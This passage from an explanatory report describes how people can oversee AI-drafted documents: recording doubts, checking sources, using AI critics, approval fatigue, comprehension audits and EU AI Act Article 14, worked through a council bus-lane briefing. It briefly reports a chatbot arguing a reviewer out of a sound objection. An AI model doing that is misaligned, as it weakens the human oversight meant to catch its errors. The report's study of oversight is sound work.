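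The drawback was that the median time spent deciding rose from about two minutes to five among students who didn't accept every suggestion. The extra time may explain some of the gain, and the request for reasons may have led students to suspect that some suggestions were bad. Half of them were bad, far more than a reviewer would normally see.

A rule that every doubt needs a reason would discourage reviewers from reporting a gut sense that something is wrong. The students' explanations also show that a stated reason can mislead. Of those who rejected the suggestion with the fictitious references, only 14 mentioned a possible factual error. Another 18 objected only that the theory contradicted their argument or was unrelated to it. Those 18 were right to reject the suggestion, but a colleague who followed up only their stated objection might never have looked for the references.

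In an experiment described earlier, people who had to type a correction whenever they flagged a figure made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. Together with the students' results, this suggests that approving a passage should take more work than flagging it. The planner would have to write why an important passage is right ("I was at the opening", "page 12 of the evaluation gives this figure"), but could mark a passage as doubtful with one click. Neither experiment tested that combination.

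A "not sure" button may not collect many doubts by itself. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, when no money was at stake, people declined to answer 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. When money was at stake, people with advice declined 7 percent of the time. The council could instead ask the planner to mark the three passages they trust least in every briefing, whether or not anything seems wrong. The planner then wouldn't have to decide whether a doubt was strong enough to mention, though most checks of the marked passages would find nothing wrong.

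### Who follows up a doubt

The record of a doubt need only include the passage, the strength of the doubt, and any reason for it. The planner should not be able to delete the record after changing their mind. Someone else with access to the sources should then check the whole passage, not just the stated reason. Asking the AI system that wrote the draft is a poor substitute, because at least one participant in an earlier experiment did so and dropped a sound objection after the chatbot argued against it.

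*Keeping an Eye on AI* divides oversight into three layers, which helps in assigning the work. Real-time oversight corrects a single output, as when a radiologist fixes one patient's report. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system or how people use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. At the council, a research assistant might settle the planner's doubt about one figure. If most of the confirmed errors concerned schemes abroad, a manager might forbid the AI system to cite such schemes without a page reference. Whoever does the check should also tell the planner the result.

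If each check takes five minutes, a council reviewer using the previous section's middle criterion would spend about 20 minutes checking for each error found, or nearly three hours if only one output in 200 were wrong.

### Checks that do not depend on the wording

Some checks give the same result no matter how well the AI writes. A reviewer can open a cited source, redo a calculation or run a program on test cases. For mathematics and some software, a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof.

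Reviewers need to know what each of these checks can miss. A source can be wrong, or only seem to support a claim. A recalculated total can match even when the figures behind it are wrong. A faulty program can pass every test its reviewer thought of, as many did in the RLHF experiment. A proof assistant confirms that a conclusion follows from the assumptions as written in the formal language, so a person still has to check that those assumptions mean what people think they mean.

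Error C shows both the strength and the limits of a formal check. Let *W* stand for "the Harbour Road lane is well enforced" and *F* for "delays on Harbour Road fell". The briefing then argues:

if *W*, then *F*

*F*

therefore *W*

A proof assistant would reject any attempted proof of this, because *F* can be true while *W* is false. But someone would first have to notice that the paragraph contains an argument and translate it for the proof assistant, and a planner who had done that would probably have seen the flaw already.

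People are more likely to check when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. The council could require the AI system to give the page number and exact sentence behind every outside figure. That might cut the time for each check from five minutes to one, and it would also expose figures for which the system has no source.

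### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that points out possible faults in another model's work. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), in which they trained a GPT-4-family model to criticise code. Part of its training data came from contractors who inserted bugs into code and described them as a reviewer would. The critic caught more bugs than people paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones than it did.

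Current models are much better at finding bugs, but false alarms remain a problem, as the earlier tests of AI reviewers on planted defects showed. There is less evidence on how people respond to a critic's warnings in ordinary documents. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes an experiment by MIT and Accenture, Chakraborty's employer, in which 140 research professionals wrote summaries from ChatGPT's output. Highlighting likely errors and omissions helped participants find them but slowed their work, though Chakraborty gives no figures for either effect. Participants with highlighting reported no more awareness of which errors to look for than the others did, so the highlighting may not have taught them anything they could use without it.

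A critic probably helps most by showing people where to look. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions often helped when they pointed people to the relevant part of a long text, which people could then check themselves. Shi and colleagues, who did not test critics, cite work by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the model's verdict.

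The council should save the planner's own marks before showing the planner the critic's comments. A planner who sees the comments first may read the sentences without comments less carefully, much as pilots overlook a fault when no warning light comes on.

### More output than people can read

All of this assumes that the reviewer has time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise.

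This is mildly reassuring, because much more obviously broken code would probably have led to more reversions. But reversions are a weak measure of the errors reviewers missed, because someone must first notice a problem, trace it to a change and decide that undoing the change is better than writing a fix. Suppose that 4 percent of changes contain an error and a quarter of those errors lead to a reversion, so the firm reverts 1 percent of changes. If the error rate rises to 6 percent and busier developers trace and revert only one error in six, the firm still reverts 1 percent. Even if the error rate stays the same, doubling the number of changes doubles the number of errors.

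Other evidence suggests that reviewers are spreading their attention more thinly. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. By the end, human reviewers wrote 36 percent as many comments per line on changes with detectable AI use as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46 percent as many on other changes. Because output grew so much, the total number of comments may not have fallen. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code was cleaner, or that AI reviewers had already raised the simple points.

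People who have to approve an AI agent's actions repeatedly can also stop paying close attention to them, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Their position paper proposes rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding pauses at important points, but it does not test these remedies. If the council's AI system starts producing twice as many briefings, the simplest response may be to accept fewer of them.

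### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose another safeguard, the comprehension audit, for companies that use AI to develop AI. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Those people may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer. If they don't understand the important parts of the work, the company must pause any release that depends on it until they do.

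The number of audits a company needs depends on how common failures are. If a share *f* of the work would fail and the auditors choose *n* pieces at random, then:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Auditors have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure in 17 audits if the failure rate is 25 percent, or in 90 audits if it is 5 percent. These figures assume that failures are independent and that auditors always recognise them.

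No company has yet piloted the audits, and Bodkin and colleagues' measurements of code review don't show whether the audits would work. Someone can also understand a piece of work without knowing whether it is right, just as a researcher can clearly explain a flawed experiment. And in the choice blindness experiments, people gave good reasons for choices they had never made. Bodkin and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by having auditors give little notice, ask follow-up questions and look for evidence of what people understood when they approved the work. A small version might suit the council. Once a month, someone could ask the planner where the figures in an approved briefing came from, which would quickly show whether anyone had opened the sources.

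### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

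The requirement to remain aware of automation bias is sensible but weak, because warning people about AI errors has made little difference in experiments. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify how much overseers must understand. Mitchell and colleagues similarly object that the people who write such rules rarely consider whether others can realistically follow them. For example, an organisation could train its overseers about automation bias and still give them too many drafts to check carefully, such as 40 a day.

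As passed in 2024, the Act was to apply these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and policing. A briefing on bus lanes is almost certainly not one of them, so the council would be setting up its review by choice.

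### The bus-lane briefing

Suppose the briefing contains claims about the city, 12 figures from elsewhere, and three arguments. The council could review it as follows, though the times are invented.

1. Before opening the briefing, the planner notes the main facts and topics they expect to find (5 minutes).
2. A research assistant opens the source for every outside figure and redoes any sums (60 minutes).
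3. The planner reads the briefing and marks the three passages they trust least, with or without a reason (15 minutes).
4. The planner writes out each argument in steps and tries to think of a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false (15 minutes).
5. An AI critic lists possible faults, and the planner marks any that seem worth checking (10 minutes).
6. The research assistant checks every marked passage and any conflict with the planner's notes, then tells the planner the results (30 minutes).

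Reviewing two pages this way takes two and a quarter hours, so the council would probably reserve it for important briefings. Looking up outside figures takes almost half of that time, but it might take 12 minutes instead of 60 if the AI system supplied page numbers and exact sentences.

The planner should notice error A at the first step, when they write down 2017 before seeing 2021. If they don't note the year, they will probably mark the sentence at the third step. Even if they are inclined to explain the conflict away, they have to mark three passages, and this one is a natural choice. The research assistant can then resolve the conflict from the council's records.

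Error B gets past the planner. If the planner's notes predict a saving of 10 to 15 percent, the 14 percent figure will look even more convincing. The research assistant catches the error at the second step by opening the evaluation of the scheme abroad and seeing that it gives 6 percent. If the AI system invented the reference as well, the assistant finds no such evaluation, and the figure comes out of the briefing. The procedure would fail if the assistant relied on a news story that repeated the wrong figure.

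The source check doesn't reveal error C, because the records confirm that delays on Harbour Road fell. The planner finds it at the fourth step by remembering that the roadworks ended at about the same time. The conclusion may still be true, so the planner changes "must be well enforced" to "may be well enforced" and asks the enforcement team how many drivers it has fined there.
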